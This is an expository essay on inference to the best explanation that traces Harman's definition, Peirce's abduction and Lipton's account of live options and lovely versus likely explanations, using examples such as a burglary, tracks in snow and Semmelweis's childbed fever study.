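# Inference to the Best Explanation: Generating Live Options and Ranking Them

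## What is inference to the best explanation, and what did Harman claim for it?

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is a pattern of reasoning in which someone believes a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Detectives, doctors and scientists reason this way, and so does almost everyone else, mostly without noticing. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman named the pattern in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). Philosophers have argued ever since about what the inference consists of and whether it gives people good reason to believe its conclusions.

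Suppose a woman comes home from work and finds her front door open, the lock broken and her valuables missing. These facts are her evidence, which she wants to explain. She concludes that a burglar broke in. This is a hypothesis, a claim that goes beyond the evidence and may be false. It is also a potential explanation, because it would explain the evidence if it were true. The claim that the house has four windows is not a potential explanation, even if it is certain, because it has no bearing on the state of the lock. The burglary hypothesis has rivals, which are other potential explanations of the same evidence. Her brother may have lost his key, forced the door and taken the valuables for safekeeping because he could no longer lock up, or her husband may have staged the burglary for the insurance money. She believes the burglary hypothesis because the other two strike her as worse explanations.

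Her reasoning is circular, in that the burglar explains the broken lock and the broken lock is a large part of her reason for believing there was a burglar. Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes the same circle in astronomy, where a star's motion away from the earth explains why its light has shifted towards red, and the red-shift is the astronomer's reason for believing in the motion. Lipton thinks the circle is harmless, and it is hard to disagree, since she can see that the lock is broken and doesn't need the burglar to establish it. IBE reverses the order one might expect, because people first ask how well each hypothesis would explain the facts and decide what to believe on that basis, instead of drawing explanations from what they already believe.

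### Deduction, induction and testing by prediction

In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all the woman's jewellery is missing, and the ring is part of her jewellery, then the ring is missing. Her inference to the burglar isn't deductive, because she could have all the same evidence if the brother were responsible. New information can also undo an inference to the best explanation, but not a valid deduction. Igor Douven gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, and then someone sees them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, that conclusion may no longer stand, even though the earlier premises are all still true.

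Enumerative induction is the inference from a sample to a whole population, or to the next case: every raven so far has been black, so all ravens are black. Lipton argues that as an account of scientific reasoning it is both too narrow and too generous. It is too narrow because scientists often infer things of a kind that does not appear in their evidence. An astronomer who finds a red-shift in one star's light might extrapolate to a red-shift in another's, but cannot get from red-shifts to motion by extrapolation. The woman is in the same position, since she may never have observed a burglar.

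Enumerative induction is too permissive because almost any set of observations fits far too many generalisations. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before the year 2000, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined by 1999 was therefore both green and grue, so a rule that lets us infer "all emeralds are green" also lets us infer "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the emeralds not examined before 2000 are blue. Ravens raise a similar puzzle. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a white shoe is an instance of the second generalisation, so the rule seems to make white shoes evidence about the colour of ravens.

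A different method is to deduce predictions from a hypothesis and check whether they come true. This lets scientists go beyond what they have observed, since a hypothesis about invisible particles can have visible consequences. Lipton objects that any hypothesis can pass such a test, using any true observation. For example, the hypothesis that Martians took the valuables entails "either Martians took the valuables or the kettle is on the stove", since any statement entails that either it or something else is true. The woman looks in the kitchen and sees the kettle on the stove, so the prediction is true and the Martian hypothesis has passed a test.

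The method also leaves out some explanations, because many generalisations explain their instances without entailing them. Harman gave this reason later, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1973), an extract from his book *Thought*. That sugar is soluble in tea explains why this spoonful dissolved, but sugar does not always dissolve, since the tea may be ice-cold or already full of sugar. Similarly, a burglary can explain a broken lock very well without entailing one, since some burglars climb through windows.

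Lipton defends IBE by arguing that it avoids both faults. An explanation may mention things that nobody has observed, so the astronomer can infer that the star is moving and the woman can infer that there was a burglar. But a hypothesis doesn't explain just anything. The colour of ravens does not explain why the sun rises, and Martian thieves do not explain the position of the kettle. When several hypotheses would explain the evidence, IBE permits belief only in the one that would explain it best.

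Lipton acknowledges that how much of an improvement this is depends on what explanation is. On the best-known philosophical account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from premises that include a law of nature. If so, a hypothesis explains more or less what it entails, and IBE amounts to testing by deduced predictions. Anyone who wants IBE to be a distinct form of inference therefore needs another account of explanation, or has to rely on ordinary judgements about which explanations are good.

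### The burglary in numbers

We can also describe the woman's reasoning with probability theory, whose three basic terms come up constantly in arguments about IBE. Suppose that in any given week burglars break into 10 of every 10,000 homes in her town. Before she sees the door, the probability that they have broken into hers this week is 0.001. This is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. Suppose also that 40 per cent of burglaries leave a scene like the one she has found. Then the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is 0.4. Finally, suppose that 1 in 10,000 homes with no burglary shows the same scene in a given week.

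Now count homes. Out of 10,000, burglars visit 10, and 4 of those have the open door, the broken lock and the missing valuables. Of the other 9,990, about 1 does. So about five homes look like hers, and burglars have been in four of them. The probability of burglary given what she has seen is about 0.8. This is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Written out:

posterior = (0.001 × 0.4) / (0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.8

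People often confuse the likelihood with the posterior, but the husband's case shows how much they can differ. If he staged a burglary, the evidence would almost certainly look exactly like this, because he would have meant it to. Staging therefore has a likelihood close to 1, compared with 0.4 for a real burglary. But suppose that only one household in 100,000 stages a burglary in a given week. The same calculation then gives staging a posterior of about 0.02, so it is forty times less probable than a real burglary even though it fits the evidence better.

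The figure of 1 in 10,000 has to cover the brother, the husband and every other way the scene could come about without a burglar, including ways no one has thought of.

### Peirce's abduction

IBE is often called "abduction", a term that the American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined for something else. Peirce set out the form of his abduction in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, from a 1903 lecture. Someone observes a surprising fact C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect that A is true. If C is the broken lock and A is the burglar, the pattern looks much like IBE.

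The difference is that Peirce's conclusion commits us to very little. We can suspect something without believing it, and Peirce wrote elsewhere that "abduction commits us to nothing", comparing a new hypothesis to a case that a court has listed for trial. In *Pragmatism*, from the same lectures, he described hypotheses as "hopeful suggestions" and thought one admissible as long as experiment could test it. For Peirce, the woman who thinks of a burglar has only begun her inquiry. She then uses deduction to work out what else should be true if a burglar came in, such as a stranger's fingerprints on the drawer or her ring in a pawnshop window. Finally, she checks whether those things are true, which Peirce called induction, and she is entitled to an opinion only after that.

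Scholars disagree about whether abduction in Peirce's sense includes thinking of the hypothesis. Peirce said that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. But Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who makes the argument must have thought of A beforehand. Douven explains this objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Peirce seems to have seen the problem, since he remarks in the same lecture that nobody can conjecture A abductively until its whole content is present in the premise.

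Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, proposes a reading that accommodates both sides by dividing Peirce's abduction into two phases. In the first, people come up with hypotheses through what Peirce called insight, a guessing instinct that he thought evolution had favoured. They need not be able to give reasons for their guesses. In Peirce's example, a physicist with a strange result could attribute it to the conjunctions of the planets, or to a magic word that the dowager empress of China happened to pronounce a year ago. There are trillions of such possibilities, yet Peirce believed that physicists hit on something close to the truth within a dozen guesses. In the second phase, people rank their guesses for testing, not for belief. They consider simplicity and breadth, but also the money, time and effort that a test would take, so the ranking can differ from an order of probability. The woman should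 perhaps start with the brother, although she thinks him an unlikely culprit, because one phone call will settle the matter.

Douven notes that Peirce never speaks of a best explanation. IBE also ends with belief, here the woman's belief that a burglar came in, at a point where Peirce's inquiry has hardly started. Harman did remark that IBE "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction, and some Peirce scholars blame that remark for decades of confusion. *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's Inference to the best explanation* (2011) even denies that Peirce's idea is a forerunner of IBE. If Mohammadian is right, both patterns involve producing and ranking explanations, so that denial seems too strong. The important point for the rest of the subject is that a hypothesis can be well worth testing but not yet worth believing.

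### Harman's paper

Harman's 1965 paper is famous for its definition of inference to the best explanation, though most of its eight pages are about other things. On that definition, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would provide a "better" explanation of the evidence "than would any other hypothesis". Several hypotheses will usually be able to explain the evidence, so the reasoner must be able to reject all the alternatives before the inference is warranted. Harman lists some considerations for judging which hypothesis is better, namely which is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more, and which is less ad hoc (less obviously made to fit the case in hand). He grants that it is a problem to say what these features are, and says he will not discuss it further. According to the book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, these remarks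 were only preliminary. The paper's two theses concern enumerative induction and knowledge.

Harman wanted to show that enumerative induction is not a separate form of warranted inference. He starts with inferences that don't seem to fit it. A detective assembles the evidence and decides that the butler did it. A scientist infers from various data that atoms exist. Someone sees another person's behaviour and infers what that person feels. None of these looks like an extrapolation from a sample. Harman admits he can't prove that they couldn't be complicated extrapolations, but he puts the burden of proof on his opponents and is confident that they will fail.

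This is the weakest part of the argument, as Weintraub (2012) says in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, because Harman shifts the burden of proof without discharging it. Her replacement is better. Strictly, enumerative induction needs the premise that every observed A was also observed to be B, and people hardly ever have such a premise. Everyone has seen fires from a distance and felt no heat, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that all fires are hot, because the best explanation of feeling nothing is that heat dissipates on the way. By contrast, if someone sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese and sometimes doesn't, the painless days do refute "cheese always gives me a migraine", since there is no plausible story on which the sufferer had a migraine and failed to feel it. So even an ordinary generalisation about fire depends on a judgement about which apparent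 exceptions can be explained away, and counting cases does not supply that judgement.

Harman then argues in the other direction, that anyone who accepts IBE needs no separate rule of enumerative induction. That rule permits the inference from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs". The inference is only sometimes reasonable, and Harman thinks inductive logicians have little to offer on when it is. He holds that it is warranted when "all As are Bs" is a better hypothesis, given everything one knows, than competitors such as the hypothesis that someone has rigged the sample. A shopper who finds that every strawberry on the top of the box is ripe should not conclude that they all are, because greengrocers have a motive for putting the good ones on top. The inference from observed black ravens to all ravens being black does not face this problem, because nobody has a similar motive for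 selecting which ravens we see. Harman concludes that enumerative induction is either not always warranted or, if understood so that it always is, an uninteresting special case of IBE.

The argument assumes that a generalisation explains its instances. Harman thinks the fact that all ravens are black does explain why the ones in the garden were black. In the 1973 book he says that the greenness of all emeralds does not cause any particular emerald to be green but can explain why it is. Others will find this a weak explanation. The inference to the next case is even harder to treat as an inference to an explanation, because "the next raven will be black" does not explain anything already observed. The 1965 paper just compares the hypothesis that the next A will be like the earlier ones with the hypothesis that it will be different, as though these were explanations.

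By 1973 Harman had changed the account to cover inferences whose conclusion does not explain the evidence. People infer statements of the form "Y because X", and they infer the best of the competing statements of that form. Suppose a doctor says that you are going to get measles. Doctors are normally right about such things, so I infer that their ability to recognise the symptoms will explain this doctor's being right. The competitors are explanations of the doctor's being wrong, for example that the doctor misread the symptoms, that you faked them, or that another disease produced them. In another of the book's examples, Omar falls down drunk in the street and dies of a heart attack, and a madman then cuts off his head. A pedestrian who sees the headless body knows that Omar is dead, although the beheading did not kill him and his death did not lead to the beheading. The pedestrian relies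 on the generalisation that people without heads are dead, and would have to rule out stories on which Omar is still alive, such as one in which doctors have joined his head to his body with hidden tubes. This account saves the claim that induction is a kind of IBE, but it stretches the definition, because what is explained now includes the conclusion (you will get measles, Omar is dead) and not just the evidence.

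The paper's second argument is about knowledge. Philosophers had recently come to accept that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. Harman's explanation is that knowledge by inference also requires the intermediate beliefs, which he calls lemmas, to be true. Suppose you read on a noticeboard that Stuart Hampshire will give a paper in Princeton tonight, and you infer that he will give a paper somewhere tonight. But the organisers cancelled the Princeton meeting weeks ago and nobody took the notice down. By luck, Hampshire is speaking at New York University instead. Your conclusion is true and you have good reason for it, but you don't know it, because you inferred it from the false belief that he would speak in Princeton.

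Testimony is the main application. When the woman's neighbour tells her that a stranger left the house with a sack, she makes two inferences to the best explanation. She infers first that he says it because he believes it, and then that he believes it because he saw it happen. In a passage that appears in *Inferring and Explaining*, Harman mentions rival explanations for each step. For the first, the speaker might have something to gain, or might have got muddled and said the opposite of what he meant. For the second, the belief might come from hallucination or bad memory.

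The same applies to print. Suppose a misprint in a reference book turns a false statement into a true one. A reader who believes the sentence has a true belief on good authority but still doesn't know it. So the reader's inference must include the lemma that the words are there because an expert believed them, not because of a printing error. If the reader is inferring the best explanation of the printed words, this lemma is that explanation, whereas an extrapolation from a record ("statements in books like this have been true, so this one is") doesn't include it.

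A defender of enumerative induction could restrict the record to statements that experts made and printers reproduced correctly, but the reader would then need a reason to put the present sentence in that class. The most likely reason is that its belonging there best explains why a sensible sentence appears in a reputable book. Harman's argument therefore holds up fairly well if readers really do make this inference. Douven observes that people who trust testimony are not normally aware of reasoning this way, so Harman needs the inference to be tacit.

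### Which explanations compete?

Harman's definition requires the inferred hypothesis to be better than its rivals, so applying it requires a way to tell which hypotheses are rivals. More than twenty years later, in *Competition for Evidential Support* (1989), Harman admitted that he could not provide one.

His example is a detective, Dan, who is investigating Albert's death. Dan considers four hypotheses about why Albert died: he was strangled, he was poisoned, his heart stopped, or no oxygen reached his brain. Strangling and poisoning compete, so Dan may accept poisoning only if it explains the state of the body better than strangling does. But poisoning and the stopped heart do not compete, so Dan can accept poisoning without showing that it is a better explanation than the stopped heart.

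Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. The hypotheses of a circular and an elliptical orbit do contradict each other, but someone might have poisoned Albert and then strangled him to make sure. In the burglary, the brother might have forced the lock in the morning and a burglar might have wandered in through the open door after lunch. Even "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" would both be true if people had examined every emerald before 2000.

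Paul Thagard, a philosopher who built computer models of explanatory reasoning, considered why scientists treated a meteorite collision and a fall in sea level as competing explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction, though both could have happened. Thagard suggested that they did so because the two were unlikely to be true together and neither helped to explain the other. Harman rejects the appeal to probability. Before one considers the evidence, almost any two hypotheses are jointly unlikely, so almost everything would compete with everything else. After one considers it, people's judgements of probability rest on their judgements about competing explanations, which is Harman's whole reason for treating IBE as a distinctive form of inference. For Harman, the woman could not have arrived at her 1 in 10,000 without first judging how good the other stories were. Philosophers who start from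 probabilities will dispute this, but on Harman's terms Thagard's suggestion is circular.

It also doesn't help to design a reasoner, whether a person or a computer program, that only thinks of competing explanations. The same problem would then arise in whatever part generates the explanations. Besides, Dan will naturally think of the stopped heart while he is considering poison.

Harman finds Thagard's other idea, about explanatory relations, more promising. Dan may have no idea how the poison works, but he can see that a stopped heart might fill in the details of a poisoning. He could also imagine a poisoning that killed Albert by prompting someone else to strangle him, but that would be a different explanation from the one he had in mind. So perhaps two hypotheses compete when using one to fill in the other would change the explanation rather than complete it. Harman has no rule for telling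 these two cases apart, and he leaves the problem unsolved. Detectives manage without a rule, but the demand to reject every alternative has no precise content until someone settles what an alternative is.

### "Any other hypothesis"

Harman's premise also compares the chosen hypothesis with every other, whether or not anyone has thought of it. It is very hard to see how anyone could establish such a premise, since Peirce's physicist would have trillions of hypotheses to get through. Later statements of IBE are more modest. Lipton, who divides the inference into a step that produces candidates and a step that ranks them, glosses IBE as inference to "the best of the available competing explanations", and adds that the best one must be good enough. The usual textbook rule, as Douven gives it, is to start from a list of candidate explanations and infer the truth of whichever explains the evidence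 best. A person can establish which candidate is best by comparing three or four explanations, but this supports the conclusion less strongly than Harman's premise would, because the true explanation may not be on the list.

The 1965 paper does not discuss how the detective thinks of the alternative explanations. Some later writers have guessed, and *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* criticizes one such guess, by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz imagines someone who sees footprints on a beach and concludes that a person has walked there. Physics allows countless other causes, including cows in sandals and the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand. Schurz proposes that the mind unconsciously scans millions of remembered scenarios and lets through only the plausible ones. The chapter objects that nobody has produced evidence of such a scan, and that a beachcomber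 who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have ruled it out, even unconsciously.

The woman with the broken lock may be in the same position. Suppose the police came to the wrong address that afternoon, forced her door and took her valuables as stolen goods. This explanation has not occurred to her, so she has not judged it worse than burglary, and nothing in Harman's account would help her notice that it was missing.

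## How does Lipton's version get from live options to a conclusion?

Harman did not explain how a reasoner arrives at a manageable list of explanations. Peter Lipton made the list part of the inference in his 1991 book, also called *Inference to the Best Explanation*, which had a longer second edition in 2004. In the opening chapter, Lipton separates two questions about reasoning that goes beyond the evidence: which principles people actually use, and whether those principles are good ones. He is mainly interested in the first. People can reason well without knowing how they do it, just as they can ride a bicycle without being able to describe how.

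Dellsén points out in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* that, on Lipton's account, explanatory considerations influence both which hypotheses people generate and which one they choose when ranking them.

### Tracks in the snow

In Lipton's example, he sees oddly shaped tracks in the snow and infers that a person on snowshoes has passed by. A trained monkey on snowshoes, or a practical joker with a snowshoe on a long pole, would have left the same tracks. Both are potential explanations, since either would explain the tracks if it were true, but nobody out for a walk considers them.

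To infer the best explanation, the walker needs a pool of explanations to choose from. Lipton's pool is a small selection of the potential explanations, the few that the reasoner takes seriously enough to compare. He calls these the live options. The pool can't be limited to true explanations, because someone who already knew which explanations were true wouldn't need the inference, and it can't include every potential explanation, because considering them all would take too long.

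The walker's background beliefs determine which hypotheses are live options. The walker believes that people in the area own snowshoes, that monkeys live in warm places, and that hardly anyone would bother to train a monkey to walk on snowshoes. The walker usually doesn't have to rule out the monkey, because it never comes to mind. The two hypotheses fit the tracks equally well, so fit with the evidence can't explain why the walker usually considers only one.

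Walker (2008), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Science*, gives a more realistic case, in which the candidate explanations were written down. In May 2008 British retail sales rose by more than in any month since comparable records began in 1986, although almost every other sign suggested that the economy was in trouble. A newspaper's economics editor offered four possible explanations: the trouble was exaggerated, the statisticians had misread their data, warm weather had brought shoppers out, or consumers wanted some fun before they had to cut their spending. Economists had too much other evidence of a downturn to believe that it was exaggerated, and the statisticians had a good record. Warm weather was plausible, but the rise was larger than a spring heatwave normally produces. That left the fourth explanation, which Walker thinks was the best because it fitted the other evidence,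 relied on familiar psychology and made the figures understandable.

The example shows both steps, but it also shows how easily an explanation can seem good. If sales had fallen in May, the same editor could have said that consumers were cutting back early. The warm weather and the last fling could also both have contributed.

### Does explanation help to choose the live options?

The first step may seem to have nothing to do with explanation. The walker leaves out the monkey because a monkey on snowshoes is very improbable, so judgements of probability seem to rule out most hypotheses, and explanation only decides between the few that remain. If so, "inference to the best explanation" is a misleading name for the whole process.

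Lipton can point out that the pool contains only hypotheses that would explain the evidence. His deeper reply concerns where background beliefs come from. In *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), he notes that the theories scientists take for granted are the results of earlier rounds of generating and ranking, and that the theory they choose today will help them assess tomorrow's. The walker's belief that snowshoes leave tracks like these would then be the result of an earlier inference to the best explanation, now used in a new one.

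This reply makes the claim about the first step depend on how the walker came to hold their beliefs. The walker probably learnt where monkeys live from a book, so the reply works only if trusting books is also an inference to the best explanation, as Harman thought. Even then, it shows only that explanatory reasoning helped produce the beliefs that now exclude the monkey from the live options, not that the monkey is excluded because it would be a poor explanation.

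Fit with background beliefs is usually listed as one good feature of an explanation, alongside others such as simplicity. Walker argues that background beliefs also determine what those other features amount to and how people apply them. For example, whether a monkey is a complicated explanation of tracks in the snow depends on what you believe about monkeys. In a town where a circus spends the winter and its monkeys perform on snowshoes, the monkey would be a simple explanation and also a live option. On this view, there is no clear line between judging a hypothesis improbable and judging it a bad explanation. That supports Lipton's claim about the first step, but it also makes the claim harder to test.

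However the live options are selected, people don't compare the hypotheses they leave out. The walker hasn't judged the monkey to be a worse explanation, and the woman with the broken lock hadn't judged the police to be one. Lipton argued in reply to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that people who are good at ranking must also be fairly good at generating candidates.

### The best of the pool, if it is good enough

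In the second step, the reasoner ranks the live options and infers the best one. Lipton adds the condition that it must be "sufficiently good" because scientists sometimes remain agnostic about the best explanation they have. Without the condition, a scientist with three bad hypotheses would have to believe the least bad one. He also restricts the ranking to explanations that compete. He asks how good is sufficiently good, but doesn't give a threshold.

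In the 1993 paper, Lipton says that when scientists test a new theory, the theories they already accept influence how they understand their instruments, how they describe the data, how plausible the new theory seems beforehand, and what bearing they think the data have on it. So two people with the same live options and observations can rank the options differently if their background beliefs differ.

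This does not settle what "best" means. Lipton thought the word had two natural meanings, and that most people who talk about the best explanation shift between them.

### Lovely and likely explanations

In an old joke, opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", which is just the power to put people to sleep. This explanation is almost certainly correct, but it adds hardly any understanding. An explanation in terms of the molecules in opium and their effect on nerve cells would add much more.

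Lipton calls an explanation likely if it is probable given all the evidence, and lovely if it would provide a lot of understanding if true. Opium's dormitive power is a likely explanation of why it makes people sleepy, but not a lovely one. Conspiracy theories are often lovely but unlikely. A theory that one secret committee arranged a dozen apparently unconnected events would explain a great deal if true, but there may be almost no reason to believe it.

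An explanation can also become less likely over time without becoming less lovely. Newton's mechanics used to be both likely and lovely. The evidence for special relativity made it less likely, but it is still as lovely an explanation of the older observations as it ever was. This is because likeliness depends on all the available evidence, while loveliness depends mainly on how the hypothesis relates to what it is supposed to explain.

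Lipton agrees that scientists infer whichever hypothesis they judge most likely, but he says that defining IBE as inference to the most likely explanation is almost uninformative. It is like saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which is true but doesn't help anyone who wants to know how they do it. A theory of inference should describe how people work out which hypothesis is probable.

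Lipton therefore understands IBE as inference to the loveliest explanation. He claims that people use loveliness as a sign of likeliness. They ask how much understanding each candidate would provide if it were true, and they judge the one that would provide the most to be the most probable. Because the question is conditional, the detective can consider how well the butler's guilt would explain the bloodstains without already knowing whether the butler is guilty.

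Harman's list of what makes a hypothesis better also seems to mix loveliness with likeliness. Being simpler and explaining more are plausibly matters of loveliness, but Harman also included being more plausible, which looks the same as likeliness. If "best" partly means plausible, it is unsurprising that the best explanation is usually probable, and the theory explains less than it seemed to.

Lipton thinks that defenders of inference to the loveliest explanation face three challenges, which he calls identification, matching and guiding. Identification means saying what makes an explanation lovely. Matching means showing that the explanations people find lovely are generally the ones they judge to be likely. Guiding means showing that people judge these explanations likely *because* they are lovely, not for some other reason that gives the same results.

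### Identification: why this rather than that?

Part of Lipton's answer to the identification challenge is a list of explanatory virtues. An explanation is better if it explains more kinds of thing (scope), explains them more exactly (precision), describes how the effect came about (mechanism), connects things that had seemed unrelated (unity), or simplifies our overall picture of the world (simplicity). He admits that some of these are hard to define, and that an explanation might count as simple in one formulation and complex in another.

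The other part is more original. An event has an enormous number of causes, and most of them don't explain it. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that which causes explain an event depends on what people want to know, which is often why one thing happened rather than another. A peasant in India may blame a famine on the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame it on the government's failure to store food. They needn't disagree, because the peasant is explaining why there is a famine this year rather than last year, and the official is explaining why there is a famine in India rather than in another country that also had a drought.

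We often ask "Why P rather than Q?" and not just "Why P?" Philosophers call P, which happened, the fact, and Q, which didn't, the foil. Lipton's standard example concerns paresis, a form of partial paralysis that can develop from untreated syphilis. Smith has paresis, and Jones does not. If Smith had untreated syphilis and Jones never had the disease, then the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Doe also had untreated syphilis but didn't develop paresis. Syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Doe has it.

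Under Lipton's difference condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must name a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. In the example, that cause is Smith's syphilis, which has no counterpart because Jones did not have syphilis.

The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a different rule, that we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis went to Monash University in Australia in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and his explanation was that Monash had invited him. This satisfies his rule, because the Monash invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. But if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still satisfy the rule, although it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. The rule also goes wrong for Smith and Doe, since Smith's syphilis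 would not have caused paresis in Doe. Lipton's rule gives the right answer in both cases, because it requires that nothing corresponding to the cause was present on the other side.

As Lyons (2006) notes in a review of the book, Lipton readily concedes that the difference condition does not cover every explanation. It works best when there are two real cases to compare, such as two patients or two years. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. There are also usually several differences between the fact and the foil, and the condition provides no way to weigh them.

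The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer an unknown cause. John Stuart Mill's method of difference says that if an effect occurs in one case but not in another, and the two cases are alike in every possible cause but one, then that one is a cause. Lipton noticed that this has the same structure as a contrastive explanation. Someone who doesn't yet know the cause of paresis can therefore ask which hypothesis would explain why Smith has it and Jones doesn't. A cause present in both patients may have contributed to Smith's illness, but it doesn't explain the contrast, so a hypothesis that cites it ranks low.

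### Matching: childbed fever in Vienna

Lipton's main example of this is Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor who worked at Vienna's General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity wards, and many women died there of childbed fever soon after giving birth. Carl Hempel, whose *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) made the case famous among philosophers, gives these figures for the share of mothers who died of it:

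| Year | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| 1848 | 1.27% | 1.33% |

In 1844 the fever killed 260 of the 3,157 mothers in the first ward. At the second ward's rate it would have killed about 73.

Semmelweis had plenty of live options. One was that the fever came from "epidemic influences", vague changes in the atmosphere that affected whole districts of the city. Others were overcrowding, poor diet or rough treatment within the hospital. All of them could in principle cause disease, and none contradicted the fact that women were dying in the first ward. On Lipton's reading, Semmelweis went beyond asking why these women had fallen ill and asked why women fell ill in the first ward rather than the second.

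Most of the candidate explanations do not answer this question. The wards were next to each other, so the atmosphere was the same for both. Hempel reports that the second ward was more crowded, partly because women tried so hard to avoid the first, and that the wards did not differ in diet. A commission blamed the medical students in the first ward for examining patients roughly, but Semmelweis replied that birth itself causes worse injuries and that the midwives who trained in the second ward examined women in much the same way. Deaths fell briefly when the number of students was halved and their examinations were cut back, but then rose higher than ever.

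A few candidate explanations did involve a difference between the wards. A priest on his way to dying patients passed through the first ward, but not the second, with an attendant who rang a bell, and one idea was that this terrified and weakened the women. Semmelweis persuaded him to take another route without the bell, and the death rate stayed the same. Women in the first ward also gave birth on their backs, while those in the second lay on their sides. Semmelweis changed the position in the first ward, and again the death rate did not change. The contrast between the wards reduced the list of candidates but did not single out an explanation, so Semmelweis also had to remove the remaining differences one at a time and see whether the death rate fell.

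Semmelweis eventually inferred a cause that was not on his original list. Early in 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, cut his finger during an autopsy and died of an illness that resembled childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that matter from the corpse had entered Kolletschka's blood, and he realised that students and doctors were carrying the same matter on their hands when they went straight from autopsies to examining women in the first ward. The midwives in the second ward did no autopsies. He told the medical staff to disinfect their hands with chlorinated lime solution before they entered the ward, and by 1848 the death rate in the first ward was slightly below that in the second.

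The infection hypothesis now explained two contrasts: why women caught the fever in the first ward rather than the second, and why women in the first ward caught it before the hand-washing rather than after. It also explained why, as Hempel describes, women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital died less often than other women in the first ward. They had already given birth when they arrived, so the students seldom examined them.

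The case is good evidence for part of the matching challenge. The hypothesis that explained the most contrasts was also the one Semmelweis judged most probable, and much of later medicine has agreed with him. Lyons adds that the failed hypotheses didn't fail by making false predictions. Overcrowding is compatible with a high death rate in the first ward, and might even have caused some of the deaths, but the hypothesis failed because it couldn't explain the contrast. Others read the case differently. The philosopher Alexander Bird, for example, sees it as the elimination of every rival but one.

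The case also shows how the first step can fail. Before Kolletschka died, Semmelweis was ranking his candidates sensibly and rejecting them for good reasons, but the correct explanation was not among them.

Lipton's general case for matching is that the explanatory virtues are also reasons for belief. Hypotheses that explain many things precisely tend to have more evidence in their favour, and he thinks the same holds for those that specify a mechanism, unify or simplify. He argues that the dormative power of opium, a likely but unlovely explanation, is not a counterexample because it doesn't compete with the molecular explanation. Scientists can accept both, so they aren't choosing an unlovely explanation over a lovely one.

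This seems right about opium, but the match between loveliness and likeliness may be partly built in. Lipton also counts fit with background beliefs as a virtue, and people will naturally find a hypothesis probable if it fits what they already believe. How much of the match is built in depends on which beliefs count. Lipton seems to mean only beliefs about what sort of thing can explain at all, such as some earlier scientists' conviction that one body can't act on another at a distance. Even these beliefs give people a reason to find an explanation unlovely that is also a reason to think it false.

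### Guiding: is loveliness really doing the work?

Even if people usually judge lovely explanations to be likely, a critic could deny that they think about explanation when they decide what to believe. Semmelweis may have been using Mill's method of difference, which involves causes and cases but not understanding. Similarly, precise hypotheses may earn more support from success just because a precise prediction is less likely to come true by luck, which is a point about probability. Lipton sees that his answer to the matching challenge strengthens this objection. The better he shows that the virtues coincide with good reasons for belief, the easier it is to suggest that people respond to the reasons and that the virtues merely accompany them.

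One of Lipton's replies is that the rival theories of inference do worse overall, because they don't cover some inferences that scientists make and give the wrong answer about others. Lyons mentions that Lipton also claims an advantage over Mill, since IBE describes how people choose between causes that they haven't observed and perhaps can't observe. Mill's method starts from a list of the circumstances in each case and finds the one that differs, but in Vienna nobody could see anything on the students' hands. Semmelweis had to suppose that something harmful was there because of what it would explain.

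Not everyone accepts this reply. *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter by Aizawa in the same book as the chapter on Harman, mentions several philosophers who think Lipton's account of such cases is no different from Mill's. In the simplest cases, such as diet and overcrowding, it is hard to see what the word "explanation" adds to the observation that the wards were alike in those respects.

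Lipton's other reply is itself an inference to the best explanation. If people judge lovely explanations to be likely, this is presumably not a coincidence. Darwin explained why organisms suit their environments by saying that the environment selects them. Lipton similarly explains the match between loveliness and judgements of likeliness by saying that scientists select their hypotheses for being lovely. He thinks critics lose the argument unless they can explain the match better.

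They have at least one promising explanation, though. People may feel that they understand something when an explanation appeals to things they already find probable, so that judgements of likeliness produce the sense of loveliness. The walker would then find the snowshoe hypothesis satisfying because it is so obviously what happened. This would explain the match just as well as Lipton's account does. The match alone cannot settle which way the influence runs, so Lipton's second reply is weaker than his first.

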